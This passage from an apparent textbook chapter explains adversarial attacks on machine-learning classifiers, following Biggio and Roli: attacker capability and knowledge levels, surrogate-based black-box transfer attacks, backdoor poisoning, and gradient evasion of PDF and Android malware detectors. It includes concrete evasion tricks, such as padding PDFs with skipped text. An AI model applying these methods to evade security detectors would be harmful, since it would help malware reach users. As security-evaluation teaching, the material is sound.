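Here f_t is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the class t that the attacker wants, so it is below zero when the attack succeeds. (For the bottle of detergent and the class "cup", it starts at 5 − 1 = 4.) The symbol Γ stands for four kinds of constraint:

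- The attacker must have the necessary edits available, for instance only additions.
- The edited object must keep the required behaviour, such as a program's malicious function.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive preprocessing, such as a tool that strips unused code from programs.

Nobody can check all of these exactly. Whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general, so Pierazzi and colleagues use automated tests instead, and judging plausibility often requires a person. The feasible set Φ in the formula for the best attack therefore has no exact description when the samples are programs. A designer can test whether a given variant seems to belong to Φ, but can't list its members as one can for the seven words of the share tip.

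Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if a real attack exists, then an attack on the feature vector also exists, under the feature constraints that follow from Γ. They prove the converse under the extra condition that the attacker can turn every permitted vector into a valid object. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Research on images therefore loses little by ignoring the difference between feature vectors and real objects, at least when the attacker supplies the digital file.

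The first result reassures a defender only if the feature constraints allow every change that real edits can make. In that case, a detector with no evading vectors has no evading programs. Suppose instead that a designer assumes the attacker will change at most 20 features and finds no evading vector. A working app whose side effects bring the total to 50 changed features could still evade the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize an earlier attack on Android detectors for a cap of this kind, which they consider less relevant once the attacker edits real apps.

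Their own attack copies working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. To give the malware a benign-looking feature, they find that feature in a harmless app and extract the code around it, including the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its parameters. They only add code, so the malicious function stays intact. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. Producing one app took a few minutes on average. The attacker in these experiments knew everything about the detector, so this is a poor estimate of the time an outsider would need. Still, the results suggest that the difficulty of building a real program is poor protection by itself.

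Biggio (2022), in *AI Security*, still listed attacks on real objects among the open challenges for security testing. One approach since then has been to keep the calculation in feature space and describe the domain better. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adds rules that connect features, for example that the ratio of two features may not exceed a third. This improves on limiting each feature separately, but it helps only where somebody can write the rule down, and Pierazzi and colleagues think the full constraints on software can't be written as a formula.

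The attacker can instead alter the programs themselves. *DeepTrust* (2025), a defence built for a competition on Android malware, warns that a feature vector that evades the detector may not correspond to any working app. The benchmark used in that competition has a separate track in which the organizers modify actual apps. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls copying code from harmless apps the most established way on Android to satisfy the constraints, and notes that the code is realistic because it comes from real apps.

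Some researchers still work only with feature vectors. In the 2026 malware experiment that used "targeted" for the output label, the attacker may raise or lower each feature by up to a fixed amount. This fits poorly with an attacker who can add code but can't safely remove it. The success rates show how sensitive the classifier is to changes in its features, but not how often a malware writer could make those changes.

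*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* concludes instead that designers should look for the remedy in the feature mapping. It argues that attackers can alter almost any feature obtained by inspecting code by padding the program with useless material, and that a general-purpose classifier can't make up for this. In their survey, Biggio and Roli had already called for features that are hard to manipulate as well as useful for telling the classes apart.

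### How strong an attacker to assume

The lectures credit two warnings about setting the limits to a textbook by Anthony Joseph and colleagues. A designer shouldn't place unnecessary or unreasonable restrictions on the attacker, because a real attacker may not respect them. The cap of 20 features would be such a restriction. But studying an omnipotent attacker reveals little about how a system will behave against real attackers, who face constraints. Biggio and Roli conclude that the designer should evaluate the system at several levels of capability.

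A comparison of two filters shows why a single level isn't enough. Suppose a second filter has the same weights as the share-tip filter, except that "campus" has a weight of −2 instead of −4, and "university" has a weight of −2 instead of −3. Both filters block anything that scores above 0. The table gives the lowest score that the spammer can reach.

| Changes allowed | Original filter | Second filter |
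|---|---|---|
| One | 2 (blocked) | 4 (blocked) |
| Two | −1 (gets through) | 2 (blocked) |
| Unlimited | −13 + 6 = −7 (gets through) | −4 (gets through) |

With unlimited changes, the spammer misspells all five suspicious words and adds both innocent ones, which lowers the original filter's score from 6 to −7. Both filters block the weakest spammer's email and let the omnipotent spammer's through, so a designer who tested only these extremes would miss the second filter's advantage, which appears only at two changes.

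### Attacks by goal and stage

In the 2018 lectures, Biggio and Roli arrange the known attacks by the attacker's goal and by the data the attacker manipulates. The table below follows theirs and marks the entries Biggio had added by 2022.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | Sponge attacks (added by 2022) | Model extraction, model inversion, membership inference |
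| Training data | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning that maximizes errors; sponge poisoning (added by 2022) | None listed |

The privacy attackers in the table query the model and study its answers. In model extraction, the attacker uses the answers to build a copy of the model. In model inversion, the attacker tries to recover sensitive data, such as the face of a user enrolled in a recognition system, by repeatedly adjusting an image so that the system reports a closer match. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's scores to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who knows little about a classifier can also use such attacks to learn more about it before attempting others.

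In the 2018 table, the cell for availability attacks on test data was empty, although the Berkeley group had classified flooding an inbox as this kind of attack. The cell now contains sponge attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume more time or energy than usual. In sponge poisoning, the attacker tampers with training so that the model consumes more time or energy when it runs.

These additions don't quite fit the table's headings. Biggio's 2022 slides still define availability attacks as misclassifications that compromise normal operation, but a model under a sponge attack may answer every query correctly while running slowly or using far more energy. The survey's definition, which is based on what legitimate users lose, covers the new attacks.

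*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a later survey devoted to the training-data row, reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning from the preceding 15 years.

The table leaves out attack specificity and error specificity, so two attacks in the same cell can still differ a lot. The lectures' backdoor example can be placed on all the axes. An attacker adds images of stop signs to the training data, each with a special mark on the sign and labelled "speed limit". The trained classifier recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies marked ones as speed limit signs.

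This is an integrity violation, because the system still works normally on unmarked signs. It is error-specific, because the attacker chose "speed limit" as the wrong answer. An attacker who only wanted cars not to stop could have accepted other classes too. Attack specificity depends on how the attacker uses the mark. Marking the sign at one junction to harm the people who drive there is a targeted attack, while marking stop signs all over a city is close to indiscriminate.

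The attacker's influence is causative and covers both the training images and the sign in the street at test time. During training, the feasible set limits how many images the attacker can add. The attacker must also be able to choose their labels, which the SpamBayes attackers could not do. At test time, the feasible set contains only marks that somebody can physically attach to a sign. The survey also describes attackers who publish a pretrained network that already contains the backdoor. The limit on the number of training images does not apply to them, because they trained the network themselves.

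Papernot and colleagues would call the goal source/target misclassification, but the backdoor attack falls outside their scope because it involves tampering with training. They also discuss a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that an untampered network misclassifies it. If that attacker wants the network to classify it as a speed limit sign, every part of the goal can match the backdoor attacker's. The influence, however, is exploratory, and the attack is an evasion attack.

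## The attacker's knowledge

In the share-tip example, a spammer who was allowed two changes to the email got it past the filter because they knew the filter's weights. Another spammer with the same limit had to estimate the weights and failed. The adversary model therefore also specifies what the attacker knows.

### Four components and four levels

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as

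θ = (D, X, f, w).

D is the training data, and X is the feature set, which determines how an email or a program becomes a vector. The learning algorithm is f, together with the objective it minimizes during training, and w is the trained parameters, such as a filter's weights. A hat marks anything the attacker has to estimate or replace. For example, D̂ is data the attacker has collected because the real training data are out of reach, and ŵ is the weights learned from D̂. The attacker's knowledge, θ, also appears in the formula for the best attack, A(D_c′, θ), so an attacker with poor estimates may calculate a poor attack.

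| Level | θ | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | Everything | Calculates the attack on the real classifier |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The features and the kind of algorithm | Collects similar data, trains the same kind of classifier and attacks that |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate learners (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The features | Does the same with another kind of classifier |
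| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | The task and roughly what kind of features matter | Queries the classifier, then trains a stand-in or searches directly for an input that gets through |

To estimate the worst case, designers assume the attacker has perfect knowledge. The surrogate-learner level also covers attackers who know the algorithm but can't easily calculate an attack on it. A decision tree, for instance, has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so the attacker may prefer to attack a smoother classifier and then try the same attack on the tree. Lowd and Meek's spammer, an early example of a black-box attacker, searched directly by sending test messages and watching which ones arrived.

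The four components leave out whether the attacker can query the classifier. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features but cannot send queries. Biggio and Roli co-wrote that paper, yet this attacker would count as gray-box in their survey. Other researchers use "black-box" for an attacker who depends entirely on queries. Anyone who claims that a system withstands black-box attacks therefore needs to state which attacker the tests assumed.

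### Training a stand-in

Below perfect knowledge, the usual method is to train a surrogate classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented at a conference in 2013, describe the procedure:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, for example by recording network traffic or gathering spam and ordinary mail from another source.
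2. The attacker sends these samples to the target and notes the label it gives each one. If the target gives no feedback, the attacker uses the true labels.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on the labelled samples.
4. The attacker calculates an attack on the surrogate, exactly as if it were the real classifier.
5. The attacker submits the altered sample to the target.

The target's labels are preferable to the true ones because the attacker wants to copy the target's mistakes as well.

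Suppose the spammer's surrogate for the share-tip filter gives "start" a weight of 3 instead of 2, "university" −4 instead of −3, and "campus" −2 instead of −4, with the correct weights for the other four words. The surrogate scores the original email 7. The best two changes against it are misspelling "start" and adding "university", which lower the score to 0, just enough to pass. The real filter scores the changed email 1 and blocks it, so the attack doesn't transfer. If the spammer can make a third change and adds "campus", the surrogate's score falls to −2 and the real filter's to −3, and the email gets through. An attacker with a surrogate therefore has reason to go well past the threshold.

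Biggio and colleagues tested the procedure on detectors of malicious PDF files. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, trained each detector on half of them, and gave the attacker 100 samples from the other half, labelled by the detector. With perfect knowledge, the attacker almost always evaded a linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. With only the surrogate, the attacker was slightly less likely to evade the detectors. Results were similar when the attacker had the true labels instead, because the detectors had classified almost all of the samples correctly.

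These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the features and the kind of classifier, and whose samples came from the same collection as the training data. A malware writer who gathers PDFs elsewhere may build a worse surrogate. Still, keeping the training files and weights secret gave these detectors little protection in the experiment.

### Papernot's synthetic queries

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) presents an attack that does not require most of this knowledge. The attacker sees only the label a remote classifier gives each input, and has neither a large dataset nor any information about the algorithm.

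The attacker starts with a few images, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, has the target label them, and trains a first surrogate. The attacker then makes a new image from each existing one:

x_new = x + λ · sgn(J(x)).

J(x) lists how fast the surrogate's score for the label the target assigned changes with each pixel. The function sgn keeps only the signs of these rates, and λ is the step size, for example a tenth of the range from black to white. The new images lie in directions in which the surrogate's output varies, where it most needs correcting. The attacker has the target label them, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The collection doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues had also tried querying the target with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from it.

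To test the attack, the researchers uploaded 50,000 images of digits to MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks automatically for its customers. The resulting network classified about 95% of digits correctly. It misclassified 84.24% of the attack images made with a surrogate that started from 150 images in the same public dataset, and 78.72% when the surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range, which is visible but leaves the digits legible.

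They repeated this with services run by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) as the surrogate. The table shows the percentage of attack images that the services misclassified. For the row with 2,000 queries, they used a refined procedure that extends only a random selection of the images in later rounds and periodically reverses the direction of the step.

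| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 (refined) | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why the logistic regression surrogate did so well after 800 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the same two rates for logistic regression after 800 queries, so it doesn't provide independent evidence on the services. It also shows that attacks transfer between different kinds of classifier, including neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees.

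The experiments are less like an attack on a company's own product than the names suggest. Papernot and colleagues chose the training data themselves, although they didn't know which model Google's Prediction API would produce from it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers were meant to train this service on their own data. Google's Cloud Vision API, by contrast, comes already trained on large amounts of Google's data.

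Biggio and Roli regard this as the same underlying idea as their 2013 procedure, and they say the 2013 experiment was the first to show that such attacks transfer, at least in a gray-box setting. The 2013 attacker already used the target's own labels, but needed a supply of realistic samples and knew what kind of classifier to train. Papernot and colleagues showed that a hundred samples and a generic surrogate can be enough. Biggio and Roli also credit a 2014 paper on neural networks by Christian Szegedy and colleagues with showing that attacks transfer when the surrogate has a different architecture.

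### When attacks transfer

Attacks transfer partly because different classifiers tend to rely on the same features, as Biggio and Roli explain in their lectures. Demontis and colleagues analysed this mathematically for evasion and for poisoning that aims to cause as many errors as possible. Their analysis approximates the target's loss by a straight line near the original input. If the attacker moves the input a small distance ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

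ε · ‖g‖ · cos φ,

where g is the target's own gradient with respect to the input, ‖g‖ is its length, and φ is the angle between the two gradients.

The length of g measures how sensitive the target is to small changes, and the designer can reduce it, for example with stronger regularization. The angle measures how well the surrogate matches the target. In the share-tip example, the gradients are the two lists of weights, and the cosine of the angle between them is 30/33, or about 0.91. A small step computed on the surrogate would therefore be 91% as effective as the best step of the same length. The two-change attack still failed because the spammer can't adjust all the words slightly and has to choose two whole changes. That choice depends more on the order of the largest weights than on the overall angle.

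The surrogate's complexity also affects how well attacks transfer. A very flexible classifier can have an irregular loss with many small peaks that depend on its training samples. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail even against the same kind of classifier trained on different data. Simpler surrogates have smoother and more stable losses, and Demontis and colleagues found that attacks crafted on them usually transfer better. They tested linear and nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, on handwritten digits, faces and the Android malware data used for DREBIN.

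Papernot and colleagues had already found that the most accurate copy of a target is not always the most useful to the attacker. They trained three surrogates for a network that recognises traffic signs, and attacks built on the one with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, attacks built on the two with 71%. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had penalised their surrogates heavily for any disagreement with the target's labels. If the later finding applies to PDF detectors, the 2013 work may have underestimated what an attacker with 100 samples could do.

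Transfer is far from certain, however. The traffic-sign surrogates misclassified at least 98.98% of the attack images calculated on them, but the target misclassified only 64% to 69%. Larger changes to the images make transfer more likely. In another test on digits, Papernot and colleagues raised the share of altered pixels from about 7% to 29%, and the average transfer rate rose from 14.70% to 55.53%. A spammer can tolerate many failures, but an attacker with only one attempt may not want to rely on a surrogate.

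### Does a black-box attacker know nothing?

Biggio and Roli dispute the claim that an attacker can succeed without any substantial knowledge of the features, algorithm or training data. An attacker knows what the classifier is for, so if it distinguishes kinds of animals, they can infer that it was trained on pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes will affect the features. For example, some malware detectors run a program and observe its behaviour. Adding code that never runs has no effect on these detectors, so an attacker who tries this learns nothing from their answers, however many queries they send. For this reason, Biggio and Roli write all four components with hats at the zero-knowledge level instead of leaving them empty.

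Papernot and colleagues write that their attacker has "no knowledge about the model", but they concede that the attacker must know roughly what goes in and what comes out, such as images and class labels. Their results show that this knowledge is useful. Queries that started from real digits worked, but queries made of random noise failed. Removing the convolutional layers, which suit a network to images, reduced transfer more than any other change they tried to the surrogate's architecture. They say the choice of architecture has a limited impact, but in one comparison the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 66% among the eight surrogates that differed from the target.

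The objection is right, but it matters more in some applications than in others. For images, every user has the necessary knowledge, because the features are the pixels and a picture of a digit is easy to draw, so calling such an attacker "black-box" does little harm. The term is more misleading for malware, where an outsider may not know whether the detector inspects code or observes behaviour, and must find out as part of the attack. Even in spam filtering, Lowd and Meek's attack sometimes failed because it found no word that affected the filter.

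The argument about training data is weaker for general-purpose services. An attacker who knows that a classifier recognises digits knows almost everything about the kind of data behind it, but can infer much less from knowing that Cloud Vision labels photographs, since Google trained it on a large collection of its own. The attacker can still collect photographs, but has less reason to think that they resemble the training data.

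### Kerckhoffs' principle and hidden models

In their lectures, Biggio and Roli warn designers not to rely on keeping knowledge from attackers. They cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. In machine learning, this means assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and can obtain some information about the training data. Biggio and Roli recommend testing several levels of attacker knowledge, as they do for capability.

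Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's only secret is a short key, which its owner can replace after a leak. A classifier has no good equivalent. Its owner can hide the weights, but the classifier has to answer users' queries, and each answer reveals something about the weights. An attacker can use these answers to train a surrogate classifier without recovering the weights themselves.

Some defences hide the gradient, which is called gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, which makes a network's gradients very small near its training examples. The defence stopped a simple gradient attack calculated on the network itself, but not the same attack calculated on a surrogate, whose gradients were still usable.

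They also tested adversarial training, in which the designer adds attack images to the training data. The table gives the percentage of attack images that the defended network misclassified. Distortion is how much each pixel may change, as a fraction of the full range.

| Distortion in training | Distortion in attack | Attack calculated on the network | Attack calculated on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
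| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12 | 38.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29 | 71.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56 | 10.30 |

In the first two rows, the attacker who used the real network did worse than the one who used a surrogate copy. An attacker who knows everything can also train a surrogate, so the extra knowledge can't be a handicap. The network's own gradient was a poor guide, so 10.12% greatly understates what a well-informed attacker could achieve. Training with larger distortions gave more genuine protection, and in the third row using the surrogate barely helped the attacker.

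The lectures also cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that a defence has made useless to an attacker. Their white-box attacks showed that recently published defences were vulnerable after all. Biggio and Roli see the original tests of those defences as violating Kerckhoffs' principle, because the tests used attacks that did not take the defence into account, and such attacks are easy to stop.

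Secrecy can still make an attack harder. If a service charges for queries or limits their number, an attack as slow as Lowd and Meek's could become impractical. But 800 queries were enough for the digit classifiers, and Papernot and colleagues note that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. A designer can also randomize the classifier's answers to make them less useful for training a surrogate. Biggio and Roli proposed this with Giorgio Fumera in 2008, and ten years later their survey still listed how much it hinders an attacker as an open question.

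## Evasion attacks: altering the input of a trained classifier

In the general attack problem, the attacker chooses altered samples D_c′ from the feasible set Φ(D_c) to maximize the objective A(D_c′, θ). In evasion, the trained classifier labels each input separately, so the attacker can solve the problem for one email or file at a time.

Take a detector with a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. If x is the original sample and x′ the altered one, the best evasion attack solves

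minimize ĝ(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

Here ĝ is the score the attacker can compute, which is g itself with perfect knowledge and a surrogate's score otherwise. The attacker wants a lower score, so the objective A is −ĝ(x′). The function d measures how far the attacker has moved the sample, and d_max is the maximum distance allowed. The vectors x_lb and x_ub set lower and upper bounds on each feature, known as a box constraint. The distance limit and the bounds together define the feasible set.

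### The share tip as an optimization problem

The email that opens "Start 2007 with a bang!" fits this form. With the words in the order start, bang, portfolio, winner, year, university, campus, the email and the filter's weights are

x = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and w = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, −3, −4).

The original score is w·x = 6. The disguised version in Biggio and Roli's lectures misspells two words and adds "campus", which gives x′ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) and a score of 3 − 4 = −1. The distance d is the number of changed words, here three. The bounds are 0 and 1 because a word is either absent or present.

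The lectures' disguise works, but it isn't the solution to the optimization problem. With three changes, the spammer could add "campus" and "university" and misspell "start", for a score of 6 − 4 − 3 − 2 = −3. In a linear filter, a given change lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the spammer has changed. The spammer can therefore find the best changes without a search, by ranking the useful ones by the size of their weights and making as many as the budget allows. According to Biggio and Roli, the early attacks on spam filters followed this rule. The rule fails for nonlinear classifiers, where the effect of adding a word can depend on every other word in the email.

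### More than two classes

A classifier with many classes calculates a score f_i(x) for each class i and outputs the class with the highest score. If k is the true class, an error-generic attacker maximizes

Ω(x′) = max_{l≠k} f_l(x′) − f_k(x′),

which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. The attack succeeds when Ω is positive. An error-specific attacker lets k stand for the desired wrong class and maximizes −Ω(x′), the score of that class minus the highest score among all the others. The constraints stay the same. (The survey prints x for x′ on the right-hand side of the first formula, evidently by mistake, since the original sample's scores are fixed.)

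The bottle of detergent in the earlier example has scores of 5 for "detergent", 4 for "sponge" and 1 for "cup". The error-generic objective starts at 4 − 5 = −1, and the error-specific objective for "cup" starts at 1 − 5 = −4. If a change to the image moves the three scores to 3, 6 and 2, the error-generic objective rises to 6 − 3 = 3 and that attack succeeds. The error-specific objective stays at 2 − 6 = −4, even though the score for "cup" has risen and the score for "detergent" has fallen, because "sponge" now has the highest score. Biggio and Roli use both objectives in their experiments on a robot's vision system.

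The way the attacker measures distance affects how the altered image looks. A limit on the sum of the changes (the ℓ₁ distance) tends to produce large changes to a few pixels, which look like scattered specks. A limit on the straight-line distance (ℓ₂) or on the largest single change (ℓ∞) tends to produce slight changes to all the pixels, which look like a faint blur.

### A detector that seemed immune

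Before 2013, published evasion attacks mainly targeted linear classifiers, and some researchers thought nonlinear ones might be safer. An experiment in Šrndić and Laskov's *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013) seemed to confirm this.

Šrndić and Laskov's detector examines how a PDF file is organized. The objects in a PDF refer to one another and form something like a tree. Each feature records whether a particular path from the root to a leaf occurs in the file. They used the 6,087 paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files of their collection. In their main laboratory test, a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and blocked 10 of about 90,000 harmless ones.

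They then attacked the detector, assuming an attacker who knows the whole model but can only add content to a file. They fooled a decision tree by adding a single feature to a malicious PDF, and a linear SVM by adding content with strongly negative weights. This second file didn't fool an SVM with an RBF kernel, so they tried what they considered the strongest conceivable imitation of a harmless file.

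For this test they trained the RBF SVM on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files and tested it on another 5,000 of each. They picked the harmless file that the SVM classified most confidently and copied all its features into each malicious test file. The number of malicious files that the SVM missed rose from 28 to 30. The paper gives this increase as 0.025%, but two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. The paper also reports that the attack had a 50% success rate against a linear SVM, and that the linear SVM's "detection accuracy" fell to about 50%. If that accuracy also counts the harmless files, the attack must have succeeded nearly every time, and the gap between the two classifiers may have been larger than the usual comparison suggests.

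Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation. They suspected that the RBF SVM's true features lie behind a nonlinear transformation that an attacker can't easily invert. They also proposed that easily interpreted classifiers are easy to evade, since the decision tree, which was the easiest to understand, was also the easiest to fool.

Šrndić and Laskov's attack method suggests a simpler explanation. In a linear classifier, a path contributes the same weight to every file that contains it, so the paths that made the harmless file score as harmless have the same effect in a malicious file. An RBF SVM scores a file by its closeness to training examples, and the merged file, which contains the paths of both originals, may not be close to any harmless example. They chose the harmless file for its own score and did not search for the additions that would most lower the malicious file's score.

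Biggio and Roli make the same objection more generally. A classifier that withstands an attack designed for another kind of classifier may still fail against an attack designed for it, so a fair comparison must test each classifier against the best attack on it.

### Following the gradient

Biggio and colleagues supplied such an attack later in 2013, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. It uses the gradient of the score, and the paper credits an earlier technique by Golland, published in 2002, as its inspiration. For the RBF SVM, the direction in which the score falls fastest is

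−∇g(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ).

Each term moves the sample directly away from a malicious training example (yᵢ = +1) or towards a legitimate one (yᵢ = −1). The weight αᵢ makes important examples count for more, and k does the same for nearby ones. The attacker therefore only needs to know which direction lowers the classifier's score from the current position, and doesn't have to invert the nonlinear transformation.

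The algorithm, called projected gradient descent, repeats a few simple steps:

1. Start from the malicious sample.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point and take a step of fixed length in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point lies outside the budget, move it back to the edge of the feasible region.
4. Repeat until further steps bring no worthwhile improvement.

Features such as word counts can't take fractional values, so Biggio and colleagues look at the neighbouring points that a real sample could occupy. They choose the change that aligns best with the gradient and also lowers the objective.

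The descent can fail by stopping at a local minimum where the score is still positive, so the detector still catches the sample. It may also reach a flat region far from all the training examples, where the gradient of an RBF SVM almost vanishes because the kernel shrinks quickly with distance. With γ = 1, the kernel is 0.37 at a squared distance of 1 from a training example but only about 0.0001 at a squared distance of 9.

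Neural networks can have flat regions for a related reason. The network in the 2013 paper converts an internal score into an output g between 0 and 1, and the gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but about 0.001 when g is 0.999. An attack may therefore make almost no progress on a file that the network classifies as malicious with high confidence.

To deal with this, Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective that draws the sample towards known legitimate data:

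minimize F(x′) = ĝ(x′) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h), under the same constraints.

The sum runs over n examples that the classifier considers legitimate and estimates how densely such examples surround x′. Here h is a bandwidth that sets how far each example's influence reaches (not the network's internal score), and λ sets the weight of the whole term. In the PDF experiments, the kernel was exp(−d/h), with h = 10, λ = 500 and at most the 50 nearest legitimate files. When all 50 are used, each file can lower F by up to 10. A file 10 keywords away lowers F by 3.7, and one 50 keywords away lowers it by 0.07.

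Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry component. The attack still uses the classifier's score at every step, unlike the copying attack on the structural detector. Moving towards legitimate data makes the path longer, so the attacker may need more changes to reach a given score. But the sample ends up in a region where the training data contains many legitimate examples and the classifier's score is more predictable. In his 2022 course, Biggio describes an alternative that needs no density estimate, in which the attacker starts the descent from a sample already in the desired class.

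### Turning a 3 into a 7

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits. They trained an SVM on 100 images to distinguish 3 from 7 and treated "3" as the malicious class. Each pixel had a grey level from 0 to 255, and the attack could change an image's grey levels by a total of 5,000, about the same as turning 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. Each step changed the grey levels by a total of 10, so the attack reached the limit after 500 steps.

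Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the SVM reliably classified the final image as a 7, although the image only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. An attacker who knew this SVM did not need the density term, since descent worked without it.

The paper says that this SVM was linear, while the lecture slides say that it had an RBF kernel. The difference matters because Biggio and Roli's survey describes these images as the first adversarial examples on this set of digits against nonlinear learning algorithms. If the paper is right, the digits show only that a linear classifier is vulnerable, which researchers already knew from spam filters. The evidence about nonlinear classifiers would then come from the PDF experiment.

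### Adding keywords to PDF files

The experiment on PDF detectors used about 100 keyword counts, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords to each file. The attacker could not decrease any count, so the lower bound x_lb equals the original counts. Biggio and colleagues capped each count at 100 so that a few unusual files wouldn't dominate. They split the 1,000 files into training and test sets in five random ways and averaged the results. They set each detector's threshold so that it blocked 0.5% of harmless files (the 2022 slides say 1%), and measured the share of malicious files it missed as the number of added keywords grew.

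| Detector | Gradient alone | With the density term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Missed almost all files after 5 to 10 additions | Missed fewer files |
| RBF SVM | More secure than the linear SVM, but still vulnerable | Missed significantly more files when γ = 1 |
| Neural network | Much more robust, because the descent stopped early on most files | Missed many more files |

These results are for an attacker with perfect knowledge. The density term also helped considerably against neural networks when the attacker had only a surrogate.

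The linear SVM was the easiest to attack because its gradient is the same for every file. The attack kept adding one keyword, usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files. Other common choices were "/OpenAction", "/Comment", "/Root" and "/PageLayout". Several of these are easy to add to a real file. For example, a malware writer can insert comments to raise the count of "/Comment" or add pages to raise the count of "/PageLayout".

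A designer who had tried only the plain gradient attack on the neural network would have concluded that it was much safer than either SVM, but adding the density term was enough to change the result. The attacker could also have lowered the internal score h instead of the output g. Lowering h always lowers g, and the gradient of h doesn't contain the factor g(1 − g), so this would have removed at least one cause of the flatness.

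Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector based on keyword counts, not the structural detector itself, and used 1,000 files, whereas Šrndić and Laskov had used hundreds of thousands. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the general explanation that a nonlinear transformation protects a classifier than against the specific result of two extra misses in 5,000.

### An attack on PDFRate

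The following year Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, used the gradient attack against PDFRate, an online service that looks for malware in PDF files. PDFRate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a file as malicious. This score has no useful gradient, so they trained an RBF SVM as a surrogate and attacked that, keeping the density term. They knew 135 of PDFRate's 202 features and could alter 68, increasing or decreasing 35 and only increasing the other 33.

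The experiment started from 100 malicious files that PDFRate had been trained on, nearly all of which scored 100%. In one version, the attacker also had PDFRate's training data. In that version, the surrogate SVM classified all 100 files as malicious before the attack and placed them all far on the harmless side afterwards. This is stronger evidence against the supposed immunity of RBF SVMs than the 2013 curves, though it again concerns different features from those of the structural detector.

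PDFRate was harder to fool than the surrogate. The median score fell to 29% when the attacker had the original training data and to 34% when the attacker had to collect a substitute. PDFRate doesn't set a threshold, but if it had blocked files scoring above 50%, at least three quarters of the attack files would have passed in both cases.

Copying from harmless files also worked much better than it had in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that did best against a classifier on their own computer. This lowered PDFRate's median score to between 28% and 42%, depending on the attacker's knowledge. The results aren't directly comparable with those from 2013 because the target this time was a random forest, but they suggest that the earlier attack was weak partly because it used the same harmless file for every sample.

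These attacks produced actual PDF files. Šrndić and Laskov inserted text in a gap near the end of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFRate's pattern matching still reads. Inserting "obj obj", for example, raises PDFRate's count of objects by two without changing what the reader displays. The attack sometimes calculated impossible feature values, such as a size of −426,760 bytes for one file. The researchers' tool ignored these and made the other changes as far as it could, which was enough for the attacks to work. An independent analysis service, Wepawet, confirmed that all the altered files were still malicious.

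### Maximum confidence and minimum distance

The attacks on PDF files continue after the sample has crossed the boundary. Biggio and colleagues argue that a sample that only just gets through is easy to stop, because the defender can adjust the threshold slightly. Their maximum-confidence attack therefore uses the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in its mistake. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

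minimize d(x, x′) subject to g(x′) < 0.

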